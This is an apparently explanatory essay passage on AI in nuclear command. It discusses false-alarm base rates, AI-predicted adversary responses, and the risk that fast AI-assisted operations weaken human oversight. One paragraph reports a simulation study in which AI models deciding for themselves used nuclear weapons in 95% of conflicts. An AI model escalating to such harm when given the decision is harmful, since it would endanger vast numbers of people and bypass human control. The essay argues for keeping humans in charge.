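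AI could give a President better information and more time to use it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that assesses whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, and other methods that could detect a faulty sensor. Detecting such faults would help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, the warning system always detects one, and a false alarm occurs on one day in 10,000. Then only about 1% of alarms are real. If AI cuts false alarms to one day in 100,000, about 9% are real. Each alarm is then far more informative, but ten out of 11 are still false. Officers who have seen false alarms become rare might trust the next alarm more than they should.

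Judging whether a launch is a real threat is also harder than detecting it because, as Agahi points out, that judgment requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. Warning officers should therefore be able to see what each sensor recorded, separately from any combined AI assessment.

Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would use AI for more than warning. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, he proposes that AI predict how an adversary might react to a strike, while humans make every decision. In his illustration, a model predicts the response to an American conventional attack on a Chinese naval base: a 68% chance of large conventional attacks, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this prediction as one input among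 several. He argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

The "if" is the difficult part. Engineers can test missile-recognition software on many real launches, but nobody can test whether a 2% chance of a nuclear strike should have been 10%, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is the most extreme case of DeBardeleben's missing measurement, and more reasoning can't supply it. Human forecasts have the same weakness, but "I doubt they would" from an adviser sounds less certain than "2%" from a model.

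Peters also mentions a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. That is alarming, but the study tested AI models that made the decisions themselves, which neither Peters nor American policy proposes. Vaddi adds that war games can be contrived and that some human players like to use the weapons. The study is a good reason to keep AI away from the decision, but it is weaker evidence of how an AI adviser would influence a human decision-maker.

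The main objection to even limited support is speed. In a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball warned that faster operations may weaken human oversight of both the key decisions and the plans behind them. He quoted the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to its mission of interpreting vast streams of data.

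His point about plans matters because a President choosing among three options in a few minutes depends on the people who chose those three, perhaps years earlier. If AI helped to write the options and nobody examined them closely, the President's freedom to choose among them adds little protection. Unlike a President in a crisis, though, planners in peacetime have time to get a second opinion, look for missing evidence and reject the model's answer.

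AI support therefore seems easiest to defend in warning, where people can test it against real launches and known sensor faults. Predictions of an adversary's behaviour belong in peacetime planning, if anywhere, because a President with ten minutes can only believe or ignore a figure like 2%, while a planner can spend a month examining how the model produced it.
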